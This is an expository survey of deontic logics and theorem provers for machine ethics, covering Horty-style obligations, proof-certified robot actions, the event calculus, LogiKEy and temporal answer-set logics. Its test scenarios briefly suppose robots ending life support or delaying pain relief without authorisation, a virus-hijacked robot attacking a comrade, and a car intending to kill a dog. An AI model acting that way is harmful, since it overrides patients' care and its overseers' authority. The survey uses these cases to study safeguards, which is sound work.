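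Rong and Ding's logic is decidable, but its decision procedure may not be practical. The procedure searches models whose number of states can grow as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. For n = 5, that is about four billion states. Rong and Ding call this a very rough upper limit and expect that a faster procedure exists. The logic also does not explain why an action is allowed or how a duty persists, so an unmet duty carries forward only if the designer adds it again at the next stage.

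### Obligations from expected value

The dominance ought does not depend on how likely each outcome is. The miners' puzzle illustrates this limitation. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Rescuers can block one shaft against a flood, which saves everyone if the miners are in it and nobody if they are in the other. If the rescuers block neither, nine miners survive. Blocking neither seems clearly right, but no action dominates another, because blocking the correct shaft would save all ten.

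*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) presents Deontic Action Model Logic, in which an agent ought to do whatever has the highest expected value. The agent simulates each available action and averages the values of the outcomes it considers possible, treating them as equally likely. Blocking either shaft has an expected value of (10 + 0)/2 = 5, while blocking neither has a value of 9, so the agent ought to block neither.

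Sun and Baniasadi, in *STIT based deontic logics for the miners puzzle*, reach the same answer within stit logic by comparing actions pessimistically, by their worst outcomes. The two methods can disagree. If blocking neither shaft saved only four miners, the pessimistic comparison would still favour it, because blocking one shaft could save none. But blocking one shaft would have the higher expected value, at five miners saved. Cignarale's logic would then produce two incompatible duties, to block A and to block B, because it makes every action that ties for the highest value obligatory. Cignarale accepts such conflicts and leaves their resolution to other work. Under Horty's definition, tied actions are only permitted, which is easier for a machine to act on.

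Expected value also makes the answer in the Professor Procrastinate case depend on how likely he is to write the review. If p is the probability that he writes it after accepting, accepting is worth 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5. Declining is worth 2, so he ought to accept only if p is more than 7/15, or about 47%. If he is certain not to write, he ought to decline, as actualists tend to think. But if all outcomes count as equally likely, accepting is worth 2.5 and he ought to accept, even if he has never finished a review. Cignarale plans to add probabilities, which a machine would need to take its own record of failures into account.

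Cignarale's notation for conditional duties can mislead. O(α|φ) is supposed to mean that the agent ought to do α on the assumption that φ, but its definition requires φ to be true after the agent does α. So φ is a result of the action, not a condition like the q in O(p/q).

One of the axioms is also wrong as printed. It makes O(α|¬φ) equivalent to "α is possible, and O(α|φ) is false". Blocking shaft A does not have the highest expected value, so O(block A|φ) is false for every φ. The axiom then makes O(block A|¬φ) true for every φ, which gives the rescuers a duty to block shaft A. The published soundness proof fails for this axiom. Adding the requirement that α has the highest expected value repairs the axiom.

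In Cignarale's second example, Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The first works almost every time, but never for people with a certain allergy, and the second works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an expected value of 50 and she ought to give it. Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If she told Alice, the expected value of the first drug would fall to 0 and Alice ought to give the second.

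Cignarale concludes that Bethany ought to inform Alice, with the result that Alice ought to give the second drug knowing of the allergy. But Bethany considers both drugs possible whether or not she speaks, so each of her options has the same expected value, (0 + 40)/2 = 20. Since ties count as obligations, she also has a duty to keep silent if nothing is specified about the result. To rule that out, the logic would have to include a prediction that Alice will give the second drug once she knows about the allergy.

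## Can a theorem prover certify that a robot's action is permitted?

Murakami's axioms for Horty's logic gave programmers a set of rules from which a machine could construct proofs. Bringsjord and colleagues used them in 2006 to illustrate their proposal that a robot should act only if there is a proof that the act is permissible. They set two conditions on behaviour:

- Robots perform only permissible actions.
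- Robots perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions.

Without the second condition, a hospital robot might comply by never doing anything.

Their main argument for proofs is that a proof justifies more trust than testing does. A robot that has passed every test can still fail the next one, but if the premises of a valid proof are true, its conclusion must be true as well. However, some premises describe the world, such as which patient is in which bed. A theorem prover cannot establish these, so a certificate is only as reliable as the information used to produce it.

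### What the method requires

The method has five parts:

- **An ethical code.** Humans choose it and engineers translate it into a logic. It classifies particular actions, such as medical procedures, as obligatory, permissible or forbidden.
- **An "ethics-free ontology".** This covers general concepts such as time, events and agents, with axioms about them, for example that "later than" is transitive.
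- **Domain facts.** These describe the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of the hospital.
- **A theorem prover.** It searches for proofs from all of these formulas.
- **A human overseer.** When the prover cannot reach a verdict, the overseer investigates with an interactive reasoning system.

Bringsjord and colleagues want the proofs to use natural deduction, in which one makes an assumption and works out what follows, much as people do. Many provers instead use resolution, which produces proofs that few people can read. An overseer who can't follow a proof is unlikely to notice a wrong premise.

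The robot suspends its behaviour while the overseer investigates. This is safe only if waiting is harmless, which it is not in the paper's example.

### Two robots in intensive care

Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain, whose medication is very expensive. R1 could, without authorisation, end its patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people. R2 could delay the pain relief to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues rank the four possible outcomes.

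| | R2 gives pain relief on time | R2 delays pain relief |
|---|---|---|
| R1 continues life support | best | bad |
| R1 ends life support | very bad | worst |

There are four candidate codes, called J, O, J-star and O-star. For each one, the prover has to determine whether the best outcome follows.

| Code | Duties | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ought to end life support | no |
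| O | R2 ought not to delay pain relief | no |
| J-star | R1 ought to end life support and R2 ought to delay pain relief | no |
| O-star | R1 ought not to end life support and R2 ought not to delay pain relief | yes |

The proof for O-star is short. If O-star is in force, R1 has a duty to continue life support and R2 has a duty to give pain relief on time. If both robots fulfill these duties, the outcome is the best one.

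The answer for code O is "no" because O gives R1 no duty. R1 might still continue life support, and the best outcome would then occur. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best outcome can be obtained only under O-star, but their queries show only that O-star is the one code that guarantees it.

The example also makes little use of Horty's theory, which derives duties by comparing the values of outcomes. Here the designers write the duties into the codes. If the ranking supplied the values, continuing life support would be the better choice for R1 whatever R2 did, and prompt pain relief would be the better choice for R2 whatever R1 did. Horty's definition would then produce both of O-star's duties without the codes.

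### What the proof takes for granted

The step from "ought" to "does" relies on an extra assumption that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. Bringsjord and colleagues call such nested obligations stringent.

In Horty's logic, this covers every duty. What an agent ought to do depends on its options, not on which one it takes, so it has the same duties on every history through the moment. An agent trivially ought to see to whatever is true on all those histories. Every duty is therefore stringent, and the assumption means that the robots always do what they ought to do.

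The assumption isn't a theorem of Horty's logic. A robot that ought to continue life support but ends it is a counterexample. Bringsjord and colleagues compare the assumption to a theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, but it is better understood as a requirement on the robot's control software. Engineers would have to verify separately that the software meets this requirement.

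The assumption also makes violations impossible to describe. If O-star is in force and R1 ends life support, the assumption implies that R1 continues it. From this contradiction, the prover could derive that any act is permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their two conditions do not cover situations in which someone has already broken a duty. They expect such situations even if robots never fail, because the humans working with the robots will sometimes fail. They use Chisholm's paradox to show how hard the problem is.

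The example also does not represent time. "Delay" is a single symbol with no connection to a clock, and the proof would be the same if it stood for an unrelated action. The logic cannot express when the medication is due, or that R2 must check a patient's identity before giving a drug.

### Putting times on duties

Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute later developed the deontic cognitive event calculus, which attaches times to an agent's beliefs, intentions and duties. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, give its obligation operator essentially this form:

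O(a, t, φ, happens(action(a, α), t′))

The formula means that at time t, agent a ought to perform action α at time t′ if φ is true. For example, at nine o'clock (the validity time) a robot might have a duty to give medicine at noon (the reference time) if the patient is in pain. The full notation also marks that the agent thinks of the action as its own, since a robot might not realise that it is "the robot in room 4".

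The calculus takes its account of change from the event calculus, a logic of how events start and end conditions. Its main axioms are:

- A condition that is true at the start remains true until an event ends it.
- If an event starts a condition, the condition is true at later times until another event ends it.
- An event has interrupted a condition between two times if it happened between them and ends that condition.

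Suppose the robot gives the medicine at noon, which starts the condition "pain relieved", and the dose wears off at four, which ends it. The prover can derive that the patient's pain is relieved at two, because nothing has ended the condition by then, but it can't derive this for six o'clock.

These axioms are enough for the rule against giving a drug before checking the patient's identity. If checking starts the condition "checked" and giving a drug ends it, the rule becomes:

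O(robot, t, ¬holds(checked, t′), ¬happens(action(robot, give), t′))

Each dose now requires a new check. A duty to record the dose within ten minutes is harder to express, because the last part of Bello and colleagues' operator names one action at one time. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) uses a simpler version of the operator, O(a, t, φ, ψ), in which ψ can be any formula, such as "the robot records the dose at some time in the next ten minutes".

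The calculus has no possible worlds or rankings. Its operators get their meaning from its rules of inference, so a faulty rule changes what a duty is. Under one rule in Bello and colleagues' list, if an agent has a duty, believes that it does and believes that the duty's condition is true, then it knows that it intends to act. Under another, an agent that intends an action perceives that the action is happening. The calculus treats whatever an agent perceives as known, and whatever it knows as true, so the action happens. As printed, these rules imply that an agent performs every duty it recognises, and does so at t, when it forms the intention, instead of at t′. This repeats the assumption about stringent obligations and adds a mistake about time. The 2019 version avoids the problem by concluding only that the agent has a goal.

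Bello and colleagues' simulation shows why intention and action have to be separate. A virus makes a robot attack an injured comrade whenever it intends to help. In the basic version the attack goes ahead, and the robot concludes from its rules for interpreting behaviour that it intended both to help and to harm. With added rules that let it monitor and control its own actions, the robot foils the hijacking. A proof that helping is permissible would have been correct in both versions but would not have protected the comrade from the virus.

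If a robot's ethical reasoning sits above its operating system and covers only obviously dangerous functions, other software can still cause unforeseen harm. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) address this risk by putting the ethical reasoning into the operating system.

### How the prover handles duties and beliefs

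Ordinary provers for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", are fast but can reach wrong conclusions about knowledge, belief and duty. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. A prover that treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the detective does know that Moe is the killer, which contradicts what we supposed.

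The group's program, ShadowProver, prevents this substitution by temporarily replacing each formula about knowledge, belief or duty with a single new symbol. It then calls a first-order prover. If that finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the rules for knowledge, belief and duty, adds the results to its premises and tries again.

As of 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved that the algorithm was sound and complete. Soundness matters more for a certificate, because an unsound prover may certify a forbidden act, while an incomplete one will miss some proofs and refer more cases to the overseer.

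### Automating the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is a traditional principle for deciding when someone may do something that has both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalised it in the calculus. Let Γ be the background information, including the facts of the situation. An action passes if it meets these conditions:

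- **F1:** Γ does not prove that the action is forbidden.
- **F2:** Γ proves that the net value of the action's effects, added up to a chosen time H, is greater than a threshold γ.
- **F3a:** Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect.
- **F3b:** Γ does not prove that the agent intends any bad effect.
- **F4:** Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good effect.

A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have had to act, is described but left out because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The printed formula for F1 has an extra negation, so an action would fail if it were provably not forbidden.

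F1 is much weaker than the 2006 standard. A robot that needs a proof of permissibility must refrain when the code doesn't cover a case, whereas F1 allows the action. F3b likewise resolves doubt about the agent's intentions in the agent's favor. Also, no procedure can always determine that a first-order formula has no proof, so if the prover runs out of time while looking for a prohibition, the robot can't determine whether F1 is true.

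To test F4, the program removes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer occurs, the bad effect counts as a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this gives odd results when both effects involve the same thing. Suppose an injection makes a patient nauseous for an hour and then cures them. Removing every formula that mentions the patient also removes the cure, so the test would presumably classify the nausea as a means, although it is only a side effect.

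They applied the conditions to two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, and the agent can save them in a way that kills a third person. In one problem, the agent switches the trolley to a side track where the third person is standing, and in the other, the agent pushes that person in front of the trolley. Each death has a value of −1, and γ is 0.5.

| | Switch the trolley | Push the person |
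|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the background | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | permitted | not permitted, because F4 fails |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. If the third person were absent, switching the trolley would still save the two people, but there would be nobody to push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that these verdicts agree with experiments on human judgement, but those experiments used 19 trolley problems and the program simulated only two.

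The running times for switching the trolley add up to between two and three seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 30 metres in that time. Faster computers would help, but the background contained only 39 formulas, and in 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues expected up to four million. A vehicle would probably have to check its general policies in advance and run only simple tests while driving.

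The method also needs access to the agent's intentions. In one of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's examples, two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, so only the other complies with the doctrine. An observer who saw only their behaviour could not tell them apart. A planning program with an explicit goal can meet this requirement fairly easily, but if a system is a black box, the verifier has to rely on what it reports about itself. The formalisation also cannot represent uncertainty, such as a 10% chance that someone is on the side track.

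### Testing many logics with the same provers

The Rensselaer group built a prover for its own calculus. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre doubt that researchers will soon agree on the best deontic logic. Their framework, LogiKEy, therefore supports many logics by translating them into higher-order logic, which can make general statements about properties and functions as well as individuals. Researchers can then use existing higher-order provers to compare how different deontic logics handle the same rules.

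LogiKEy has three layers: the logics, the ethical or legal rules written in them, and the applications that use those rules. If the rules produce an absurd result, the designer can change the logic they are written in.

The translation works by writing out what each formula means. A sentence p becomes a function that returns true or false for each world. Op then becomes a function that returns true at world w if p is true at every world that is ideal relative to w:

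Op = λw. ∀v (R(w, v) → p(v))

Here λw introduces a function of w, and R(w, v) means that v is ideal relative to w. Also requiring that every world has at least one ideal world yields SDL. For conditional obligations, R ranks the worlds instead. LogiKEy's version of one such logic, Åqvist's system E, is about 30 lines of code.

The main tool is Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. Its Sledgehammer component sends problems to automatic provers, and its Nitpick component looks for models in which a formula is false. Nitpick is particularly useful to an overseer because a counterexample shows why there is no proof, while a prover that runs out of time doesn't show whether a proof exists.

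Benzmüller and colleagues tested the approach on European data protection law, with three rules about personal data:

- The company must process the data lawfully.
- If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- If it has processed the data lawfully, it must keep them.

In the example, the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. In SDL, the rules contradict one another, and the prover derived duties to erase the data, to keep it, and to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. In system E, Nitpick found a model in which all the rules and facts are true, and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary.

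This is an improvement, but the published test of system E doesn't check whether the company should erase Peter's data. E contains a duty to erase them given that the processing was unlawful. E doesn't allow factual detachment, so it can't derive an unconditional duty to erase them from the fact that the processing was unlawful. In the best worlds the company processed the data lawfully and kept them, so the unconditional duty is to keep them. A compliance program would have to check the duty given unlawful processing, or it would give the company the wrong advice.

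In an earlier test, two provers did derive the duty to erase. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre's *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure* used input/output logic, which treats norms as rules that take facts as input and return obligations. Given the unlawful processing as input, the provers finished within a few milliseconds, although this version only approximated the logic.

LogiKEy can also check longer moral arguments. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded this argument in an extended version of Carmo and Jones's logic, and the provers helped them find and fix some minor problems in the argument. The resulting proof shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the encoded premises, but a critic can still reject those premises.

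### Is the translation itself correct?

A proof in higher-order logic certifies a result in a deontic logic only if the translation from the deontic logic is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the deontic logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Benzmüller and colleagues require a proof of faithfulness for each logic. A proof on paper doesn't guarantee bug-free code, so they also recommend testing against benchmarks.

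*Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) presents a way to automate part of this work. LogiKEy normally uses "shallow" translations, which replace a formula with its meaning. A "deep" translation keeps the formula as data, so a program can also reason about its structure. With both versions in the same system, a prover can check that they agree. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) makes this combination part of the LogiKEy method, partly because shallow translations lose the original syntax.

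Researchers have also used LogiKEy to check reasoning by language models. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) treats the logic as an adjustable setting, with SDL among the options. The choice of logic could matter a great deal for questions about duties, since the same rules can be contradictory in one logic and consistent in another, as the data protection example shows.

Reasoning about time remains difficult for these tools. When a student tried temporal stit logic in LogiKEy, the model finder could not help, because that logic requires infinite models and the finder searches only finite ones. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) reports a similar problem with van Berkel and Lyon's logic. The provers derived most of its axioms and refuted none, but Nitpick found no models, probably for the same reason. Without models, a designer can't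 confirm that a set of rules is consistent.

Lawniczak and Benzmüller had more success with the parts of the Act that don't involve time or individual agents. They encoded some of its prohibitions, along with contrary-to-duty rules such as the duty to take corrective action when a high-risk system doesn't comply. In Carmo and Jones's logic, the provers derived the expected duties and Nitpick found counterexamples to false ones. They also added agents to this logic in two ways. Nitpick found models with at most two worlds for one version and only one world for the other. The second version also handled contrary-to-duty rules poorly.

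The Act also requires importers to verify that a high-risk system conforms to the rules before they place it on the market. Lawniczak and Benzmüller suggest tense logic for such duties, but their experiments did not include it.

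## How are exceptions, conflicts and cancelled duties handled over time?

In classical logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion. If a theorem prover can derive that a robot must keep a door locked, it can still derive this after we add the premise that the building is on fire. Most real rules are not meant to work this way. Kowalski and Satoh's *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* gives an example from table manners, in which one rule forbids eating with the fingers and another says to eat cold asparagus with the fingers if it is served. In SDL, the two rules contradict each other once the asparagus is served. People read the second rule as an exception, so a diner who sees the asparagus withdraws the conclusion that fingers are forbidden.

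### Rules that hold by default

Defeasible deontic logic has three kinds of rule: strict rules, defeasible rules and defeaters. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows. The conclusion of a defeasible rule follows if no applicable rule opposes it, or if stronger rules override every applicable rule that does. When two conflicting defeasible rules apply and neither is stronger, neither conclusion follows. A defeater can block other conclusions but cannot establish one. The invoice rules of Governatori and colleagues come from a temporal version of this logic, in which the duty to pay continues by default until a payment ends it. Soldà and colleagues point out that this version reasons about particular times and intervals, without operators such as "until", and that it still had no theorem prover in 2025. Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, implemented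 the version without time in answer set programming (ASP) and tested its performance on a set of benchmarks.

ASP is a way of programming with default rules. In *deolingo*, Cabalar and Moar give the example of a lamp that is on if the power is on and there is no evidence that the bulb is broken. Given only that the power is on, the program concludes that the lamp is on. If we add the fact that the bulb is broken, the program no longer draws that conclusion.

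The program's output is called an answer set, a set of facts that the rules fully support. To test a set, one deletes every rule that relies on the absence of something in the set, removes the "no evidence that" conditions from the remaining rules, and works out which facts those rules produce. The set is an answer set if it matches these facts exactly. A program can have several answer sets. For example, if someone has hit the bulb and may have broken it, the light is on in one answer set and the bulb is broken in the other.

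### Not forbidden, or explicitly permitted?

ASP has two kinds of negation. Default negation, "not p", means there is no evidence for p. Explicit negation, ¬p, means there is evidence against p. A program may have neither p nor ¬p, so it can distinguish an act that is explicitly permitted from one that is merely not forbidden. SDL cannot make this distinction, because in SDL an act is permitted whenever it isn't forbidden.

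In *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre illustrate the distinction with a new neighbour who doesn't know the local rules about fences and plans to build one if it is permitted.

- An adventurous neighbour builds if not F(fence), that is, if nothing shows that fences are forbidden.
- A cautious neighbour builds only if ¬F(fence), that is, if something shows that fences are not forbidden.

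Without further information, the adventurous neighbour builds and the cautious one doesn't. If both learn of the ban, the adventurous neighbour withdraws the decision to build. A designer can also set the default for a whole list of acts, either permitting whatever is not explicitly forbidden or forbidding whatever is not explicitly permitted. The second default is safer for a hospital robot that handles drugs, but it would stop the robot from doing many harmless things that nobody thought to list.

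The distinction becomes harder to apply when rules conflict. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) discusses the Sea Watch 3, a rescue ship that the Italian government banned from rescuing migrants in certain waters in 2019. Under maritime law, a ship must assist a vessel in distress nearby, and a ship that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear. If neither the ban nor the duty to assist prevails, did the ship have to keep clear?

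Governatori proves that the standard ways of interpreting logic programs do not support the argument that, because the conflict leaves no effective duty to assist, the ship was permitted not to assist and had to leave. The program has two answer sets, one with a duty to assist and one with a duty not to. Permission not to assist appears only in the second, and a cautious reasoner accepts only what is true in both, so it does not conclude that the ship had to leave. That seems the better result here, and an Italian tribunal later decided that maritime law prevailed. But some legal applications need to draw conclusions from the absence of any duty in force after a conflict, and a programmer would have to obtain these in some other way.

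### When an act is both required and forbidden

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) proposes representing obligations and prohibitions as constraints in ASP. A plain constraint discards every answer set in which the agent breaks the duty, so a designer who needs rules for what happens after a violation has to write the constraint to allow for violations. Cabalar and colleagues instead treat Op and Fp as facts separate from p. Op and ¬p can then both be true, which means that the agent has violated the duty.

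Their logic, called DELX, replaces axiom D with a weaker rule:

Op ∧ Fp ∧ not p ∧ not ¬p → contradiction

An act can't be both obligatory and forbidden until it is known whether the agent does it. Once that is known, both norms can hold, and one of them has been violated. In the Sea Watch case, a program with both norms and no exceptions would have no answer set until it was known whether the ship assisted. If the ship did assist, the program would have an answer set in which the ship had fulfilled the duty to assist and violated the ban.

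The weaker rule also makes the gentle murder example consistent. The killer has violated the ban on killing, so that ban can coexist with the duty to kill gently and the duty to kill that follows from it. The ban stays in force, so the program can still record the violation. An exception, by contrast, stops a ban from applying. In the holiday cottages example, Cabalar and colleagues rewrite the ban on fences as a default that applies unless there is an explicit permission, and they give seaside cottages that permission, so only inland owners can violate the ban.

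Conditional duties can be defaults too. In DELX, if Jones helps his neighbours, or if he ought to help them and nothing shows that he won't, he ought to tell them that he is coming. The program therefore starts with a duty to tell. Once the fact that Jones is not going is added, the program withdraws this duty and derives that he must not tell. This combines factual and deontic detachment without a contradiction. It leaves open what should justify adding that fact, such as whether Jones's intention to stay at home is enough.

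Missing information can also make a harmless set of rules inconsistent. Suppose an inland cottage has a fence of unknown colour, and a ban on fences implies a ban on white fences. The owner then has a duty to have a white fence and a duty not to have one. Because the colour is unknown, there is no answer set. Cabalar and colleagues fix this by deriving the ban on white fences only if the owner has not already violated the ban on fences.

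A planner that generates both options faces the opposite problem. If it considers one future in which the ship assists and another in which it doesn't, each future specifies whether the act occurs, so neither is inconsistent. Each contains one violation, and the weaker rule does not indicate which is worse. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give each norm a weight and have the agent minimise the total weight of the norms it violates. If a designer gave the duty to assist a weight of 10 and the ban a weight of 1, the ship would assist. In their logic, an act can be both obligatory and forbidden even before anyone has acted. Kowalski and Satoh restate each duty as a choice between fulfilling it and accepting a worse alternative, and then rank the outcomes, although they allow for conflicts in which the outcomes can't be compared.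 In both systems, the designer has to decide which violations are worse.

### A template for duties that last

Soldà and colleagues extend DELX to timelines. Their logic, DeoTEL, has operators such as "next", "always" and "until", and applies the weakened consistency rule at every moment. It represents lasting duties with repeaters, the symbols that copy a formula from one moment to the next. A repeater is written Rep_S(α), where α is the formula and S is the set of stopping conditions. Two rules determine how it works:

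- **Derivation:** whenever Rep_S(α) is true, α is true.
- **Propagation:** if Rep_S(α) is true and no condition in S is true, Rep_S(α) is also true at the next moment, unless another rule cancels it there.

With δ for the deadline, maintenance and achievement obligations are then:

- M_δ(p) = Rep_{δ}(Op)
- A_δ(p) = Rep_{δ, p}((δ ∨ p) → Op)

M renews the duty to do p at every moment. But A carries forward only a conditional, so no duty appears until the agent does p or the deadline arrives.

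Both cases include the deadline itself. Propagation depends on whether a stopping condition is true now, so a repeater that reaches the deadline is still in force at that moment and stops afterwards.

### Quarantine and a false report

Soldà and colleagues test their logic on a version of Chisholm's paradox about a pandemic:

- **A:** Anyone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative.
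- **B:** Anyone who tests positive while in quarantine must report the quarantine before they test negative.
- **C:** Anyone who is violating the duty to quarantine must not report being in quarantine.

With p for a positive test, q for being in quarantine, r for reporting it and n for a negative test, the rules become:

- A: always (p → M_n(q))
- B: always ((p ∧ q) → A_n(r))
- C: always ((Oq ∧ ¬q) → Fr)

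Suppose someone tests positive on Monday while in quarantine, leaves on Wednesday and tests negative on Thursday, without ever going back.

| Day | What happens | Duty to quarantine | Duty to report | Is reporting forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | tests positive, in quarantine | fulfilled | can wait | no |
| Tuesday | in quarantine | fulfilled | can wait | no |
| Wednesday | out | violated | can wait | yes |
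| Thursday | out, tests negative | violated | due | yes |

On Thursday the person must report, because it is the last chance to do so, and must not report, because the report would now be false. The person could have avoided this conflict by reporting on Monday or Tuesday, or by going back into quarantine on Thursday and reporting then. A report on Wednesday would have fulfilled B but violated C.

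DeoTEL's conclusion about Thursday depends on the facts in the program. If the person reports, B is fulfilled and C is violated. If the program explicitly states that the person did not report, B is violated and C is fulfilled. If there is no information either way, the program has no answer set. A monitoring program that found no report on file would therefore fail unless it had a rule for inferring from a missing report that the person did not report. It would also need complete records to detect the first violation, because rule C requires evidence that the person was out of quarantine.

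The dilemma arises only if the duty to quarantine includes the deadline itself. If the duty ended as soon as the person tested negative, there would be no violation on Thursday and no ban on reporting. "Until they test negative" could mean either, so a designer has to find out which the health authority intended.

### The fine, the end of lockdown and the emergency

The next rule makes anyone who violates the quarantine pay a fine by the end of the month. With f for paying and m for the end of the month, it is:

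- D: always ((Oq ∧ ¬q) → A_m(f))

Wednesday's violation creates this duty. Thursday's violation does not add a second fine, because A_m(f) is a single proposition and is already true. A health authority that charged for each day would need a separate repeater for each day's fine.

Lockdowns also end, and rule E then cancels the duties to quarantine and to report:

- E: always (lockdown ends → ¬M_n(q)), and likewise for A_n(r)

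If the lockdown ends on Thursday, neither repeater continues from Wednesday to Thursday. The person no longer has a duty to quarantine, so there is no violation that day, no ban on reporting and no dilemma. Wednesday's violation remains on the record, and the person still owes the fine because rule E does not cancel it.

Rule E is too simple. If someone tests positive on the day the lockdown ends, rule A makes M_n(q) true and rule E makes it false, so the program has no answer set. If "lockdown ends" is true only on that day, someone who tests positive a week later must go into quarantine even though there is no lockdown. Adding "if there is a lockdown" to the conditions of A and B would fix both problems.

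An emergency should suspend the quarantine instead of ending it. Soldà and colleagues therefore replace A with a default version, under which a person must stay in quarantine unless they have explicit permission not to. Rule F gives this permission from the start of an emergency until someone resolves it. If a fire breaks out on Wednesday and firefighters put it out the same day, leaving on Wednesday violates nothing. The quarantine repeater stays active, so the person must be in quarantine again on Thursday, without a new order. To keep rule E, a designer would have to change it to cancel the default version, which is a different repeater from A.

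The exception can make the rules require a false report. Suppose the fire lasts until Thursday and the person is still out when the negative test arrives. Being out is permitted, so rule C does not apply and the rules no longer forbid the false report, but the duty to report quarantine still applies. It would be better for C to forbid the report whenever the person is out of quarantine, and for F to suspend the duty to report as well.

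### Obligations in front of whole formulas

Giordano, Martelli and Dupré (2013) developed the closest earlier system, presented in *Temporal deontic action logic for the verification of compliance to norms*, to check whether business processes comply with regulations. They also combined ASP with temporal and deontic operators, but placed O in front of temporal formulas containing "next" and "until", so a duty to report before testing negative is a single obligation about the whole timeline.

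Soldà and colleagues object mainly to the unstated duties that such an obligation implies. For example, a rule that requires payment by the end of January would also imply a duty to pay by the end of February. DeoTEL avoids these duties because its repeaters for different deadlines are separate propositions, and neither follows from the other.

But a program could leave derived duties out of its count, and such duties are sometimes useful. Suppose one regulation requires a report within three days and another requires it within seven. In a logic with O in front of the whole formula, the second duty can be derived from the first, which shows that the second regulation adds nothing. DeoTEL does not derive the second duty from the first, and Soldà and colleagues acknowledge that its limited ability to derive temporal obligations may be a drawback.

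Their objection about conflicts is stronger. Giordano and colleagues use SDL's obligation operator O, so an act can never be both obligatory and forbidden, even after a violation. Both the gentle murder and Thursday's dilemma would therefore be inconsistent whatever the agent did. Cancellation is possible in both systems.

The simple treatment of O in DELX and DeoTEL causes a problem with choices. In both, O(p ∨ q) means the same as Op ∨ Oq. This makes Ross's paradox harmless, because "you ought to mail the letter or burn it" means only that you have at least one of the two duties, which is true if you ought to mail it. But if a patient must report by phone or by email, the program produces one answer set with a duty to phone and another with a duty to email. In the first, a patient who emails but doesn't phone has violated a duty, although the rule allowed either.

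A logic called MDEL, presented at the logic programming conference LPNMR (2026), properly represents duties with a choice of means and keeps the weakened consistency rule. It gives the same results as DELX when O and F apply only to simple facts and their explicit negations. MDEL extends the version without time, so lasting duties with a choice of means still need a solution.

### How hard is the reasoning, and does it run?

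Deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has any answer set is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case any algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the length of the theory. For DELX programs, which don't represent time, the same question is only NP-complete if no rule has an "or" in its conclusion.

The high computational complexity comes from the underlying temporal logic, which can express very hard planning problems. In one of these, an agent must find a sequence of actions guaranteed to reach its goal, even though it doesn't fully know the starting situation or what its actions will do.

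Soldà and colleagues also identify a fragment that is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed grows only polynomially, although the running time may still grow very fast. Its rules must meet two main conditions:

- What happens later cannot determine what was true earlier. A rule such as "if the alarm sounds tomorrow, the door is open today" is not allowed.
- Facts cannot support one another in a circle.

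According to Soldà and colleagues, all the examples in their paper fit these restrictions, and so do classical planning problems, where the agent knows the starting situation and the effects of its actions. A program can translate this fragment into LTL formulas that are not much longer than the originals. Engineers could use existing LTL tools to check whether a set of norms and actions guarantees a property, for example that a patient who breaks quarantine always owes a fine.

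DeoTEL as a whole can be translated into ordinary temporal ASP. The translation replaces Op and Fp with new propositions and adds the weakened consistency rule as a constraint. A solver such as Potassco's *telingo*, which handles ASP programs with temporal formulas, could then search for answer sets. The 2025 paper contains no experiments and leaves the implementation to future work.

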